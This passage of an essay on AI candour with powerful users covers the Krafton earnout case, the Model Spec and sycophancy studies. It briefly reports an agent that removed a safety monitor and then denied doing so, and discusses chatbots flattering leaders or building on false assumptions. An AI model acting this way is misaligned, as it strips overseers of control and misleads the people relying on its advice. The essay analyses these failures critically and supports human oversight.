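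These figures are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how models treat powerful users. The test has fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec, too few to measure compliance with any single rule well. The conversations are also simple and everyday. In one, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three. A model can pass that test and still flatter a minister about his reform. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and they tested an earlier version of the Spec. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new one.

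Written rules are still useful because outsiders can hold a developer to them. But the rules need to cover difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do when the Spec's values conflict.

### What ChatGPT told Krafton's chief executive

*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026, the judge's opinion), a Delaware court case, shows what one chief executive did with unwelcome advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought the American studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct.

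In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an extra payment of about $192 million. Krafton valued the studio at only about $94 million in its analysis. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and feared that people would think he was a "pushover".

On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT and got much the same bad news, that the payment would be "difficult to cancel".

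He kept asking, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the payment or take over the studio. When he then asked what Krafton should do if it could not reach a deal, ChatGPT wrote a strategy that included locking down the studio's publishing rights, telling fans that Krafton was protecting the quality of the game, and preparing material for a legal defence.

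Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. It locked the studio out of Steam, the online store where the studio planned to release the game, and on 1 July it dismissed all three leaders. In March 2026 Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill, gave the studio extra time to earn the payment, and left damages for later.

Kim admitted at the trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the payment. We know about ChatGPT's answer in that chat only because he complained to Park that it now "starts to answer" that way, which may mean its earlier answers had been more hopeful. The strategy survives because Kim shared it with a colleague, but without the full chats nobody can tell whether ChatGPT repeated its warning when it wrote the strategy.

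ChatGPT was therefore candid at least once, but this did not stop Kim. He could ignore an answer he disliked and ask a question that assumed he would go ahead. A human advisor could have given in to him in the same way, but Park had at least put her warning in a message that he could not erase from the case.

The law may make such warnings harder to hide. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, by the law firm Sidley, points out that an executive's prompts to a chatbot may become evidence in court and may not have the protection that applies to legal advice. This gives an executive a reason to take a chatbot's warnings seriously, but also a reason to avoid asking for them or to delete them afterwards. A company that wants a record of warnings should keep it where the chief executive can't delete it.

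### Quoting a text and offering a remedy

Assyrian scholars made bad omens easier to report by quoting standard texts and by offering rituals such as the *namburbi*. Both techniques have counterparts in the Krafton case.

When Kim learned that the payment was difficult to cancel, he blamed the contract, calling it one "under which we can only be dragged around", and seems not to have blamed Park or ChatGPT. Park then sent him the clause that gave the studio's leaders control. An AI system can likewise quote the clause, safety standard or audit its warning depends on. The leader can then direct his anger at the text, and his lawyers can check that the quotation is accurate and complete. But Kim had the clause in early June and went ahead anyway, so quoting a text may protect the adviser without changing the decision.

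A leader's staff can also cite an authoritative source to push a model towards the answer they want. Shapira and colleagues found that models were especially likely to accept a false claim when it came from a lookup tool they had used. Most models were nearly as likely to accept it when the user said the tool had returned it. An aide who typed that the legal database listed the plan as approved might get a favourable answer, even if he had never opened the database. The model should say which sources it has read itself and which it knows only from the user.

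Remedies carry a different risk. A good remedy, like a *namburbi*, addresses the danger itself. For example, a model that warns that a product will miss its launch date can suggest dropping two features so that the rest is ready in time. But after Park had warned Kim about a lawsuit, ChatGPT's strategy offered Kim ways around the contract that made a lawsuit more likely. As with the substitute king, the remedy also harmed other people, in this case the three leaders who lost their jobs.

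A remedy is therefore helpful only if it reduces the danger described in the warning. A model could make this easy to judge by repeating the warning next to the remedy and estimating how much risk would remain. The Krafton case is one example, so it doesn't show how often leaders accept bad news more readily when it comes with a remedy.

### When does softening become distortion?

A model can word bad news gently without hiding it. Suppose it estimates that a project has a 70 per cent chance of failing. It could write, "This will be hard to hear after a year of work, but the project will probably fail," or it could write, "The timetable is ambitious, and the team's commitment is a real strength." Both statements may be true, but a leader who read only the second might think the chance of failure was 30 per cent.

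One way to test for this difference is to show the answer to a colleague who has not seen the model's estimate and ask how likely the project is to fail. The model has only softened the news if the colleague's guess is close to its estimate of 70 per cent, but has distorted it if the guess is 30. Kalbu's word "obscure" would have failed this test.

Li and colleagues make a similar distinction. They count praise, reassurance or hedging as sycophantic if it misleads the user or replaces a correction. They treat a slightly soft tone as a mild fault and support for a user's doubtful reasoning as a more serious one. They also consider what might happen if the user acts on the answer. The same vague sentence does more damage in advice about a drug than in advice about a holiday. So far they have tried their scheme on only 48 examples.

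Their definition of sycophancy also covers answers that build on a false assumption without questioning it. Kim's request for a plan assumed that Krafton could take control of the studio, which the contract did not allow. If ChatGPT wrote the plan without mentioning this, its answer was probably sycophantic under that definition, even if every step was practical.

Developers can make models candid without making them cold, because the replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments swayed people through their content, not their tone.

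### Who can undo a model's candour?

A king who disliked a scholar's honest advice could dismiss him. A leader who dislikes an AI system's answer may also be able to have the system retrained, but the easiest way to get a different answer is to reword the question. If a model flatters him in 10 per cent of its answers and he asks ten versions of the question, he has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one flattering answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the answers are independent). This is like a king killing sheep until one has a favourable liver. A record of every version he asked would reveal this, provided that somebody else could read it.

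A leader can also change the model's instructions. According to Constantin, most rules in the Model Spec are defaults that users and developers may change. This is reasonable for a novelist who wants a character to flatter the king, but it may also let the leader switch off some of the rules that protect him from flattery. Chinese critics had the same problem when an emperor promised them safety and then changed his mind.

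An organisation that runs its own copy of an open model can also retrain it. Consistency training teaches a model to imitate a chosen set of answers, so if those answers were flattering, the model would learn to flatter. Finally, the leader can replace the model with one he finds more agreeable.

A developer can set limits that its customers cannot remove, but a powerful customer may object to the developer having that influence. The US Department of Defense and Anthropic have been fighting over this in court. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk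 Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had ruled in August that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The two sides were arguing about how the military could use Claude, not about whether Claude flattered generals. But the government's argument would also apply to advice. A supplier that can alter a model after selling it could slant the advice a minister gets from it, and the minister could not easily tell slanted advice from candid advice. Ashurbanipal had a similar reason to be careful with reports from Babylon after his brother rebelled there.

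If the government had complete control of the model, however, officials could remove its candour as easily as a supplier could slant its advice. One compromise would be a fixed version that neither side can change without the other knowing, and a set of test questions that both can run. This would make secret changes to the model's advice easier to detect, though it would not settle what the military may use the model for.

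### Does candour make an AI disobedient?

Some people may worry that a model trained to resist its principal's wishes is dangerous. A model that resists a user who is wrong about medicine might also resist one who wants to correct it or switch it off. The worry has some basis. Constantin mentions that, a week before the new Model Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor and later denied it.

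That agent disobeyed without being candid. A candid agent would have left the monitor running and said that it thought the monitor was getting in the way. The parts of OpenAI's Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes make a similar distinction. A model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked, such as the likely effect of an angry email, and help him think again. But it must not treat its own guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. It should also support human oversight and attempts to shut it down, and say so when it disagrees.

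Candour leaves the decision with the principal. In the Krafton case, a candid model would have told Kim that his plan would probably break the contract. It would not have secretly weakened the plan or written to the studio's founders behind his back. An advisor who hides bad news takes part of the decision away from the ruler. Kalbu's circle did this to Sennacherib, who did not know he needed a ritual and so could not decide whether to perform it.

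A persuasive advisor can control a decision without disobeying anyone, by exaggerating the dangers of every option except the one they prefer. Chinese officials used portents in this way to get rid of ministers and oppose reforms. The test for exaggerated warnings is the same as for softened news, which is whether the reader comes away with the model's own estimate of the risk. If a model believes a plan has a 30 per cent chance of failing, it should not leave its reader thinking the chance is 70 per cent.

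Leaving the decision with the principal also does not protect anyone else. A model could warn Kim honestly and then help him carry out the plan. A developer therefore has to write one rule about telling him the truth and another about refusing to help. A model that refuses openly is still being candid, because the principal knows what it will not do and can look for help elsewhere.

It may also be unclear who the principal is. Kim was using ChatGPT to make decisions for a company that had a board and shareholders. A board could have the company's AI system send a copy of every serious legal warning to the legal department, and tell the chief executive about this in advance. The model would not have to decide when to bypass him. He could still reject its advice, but deleting the chat would no longer erase the warning.
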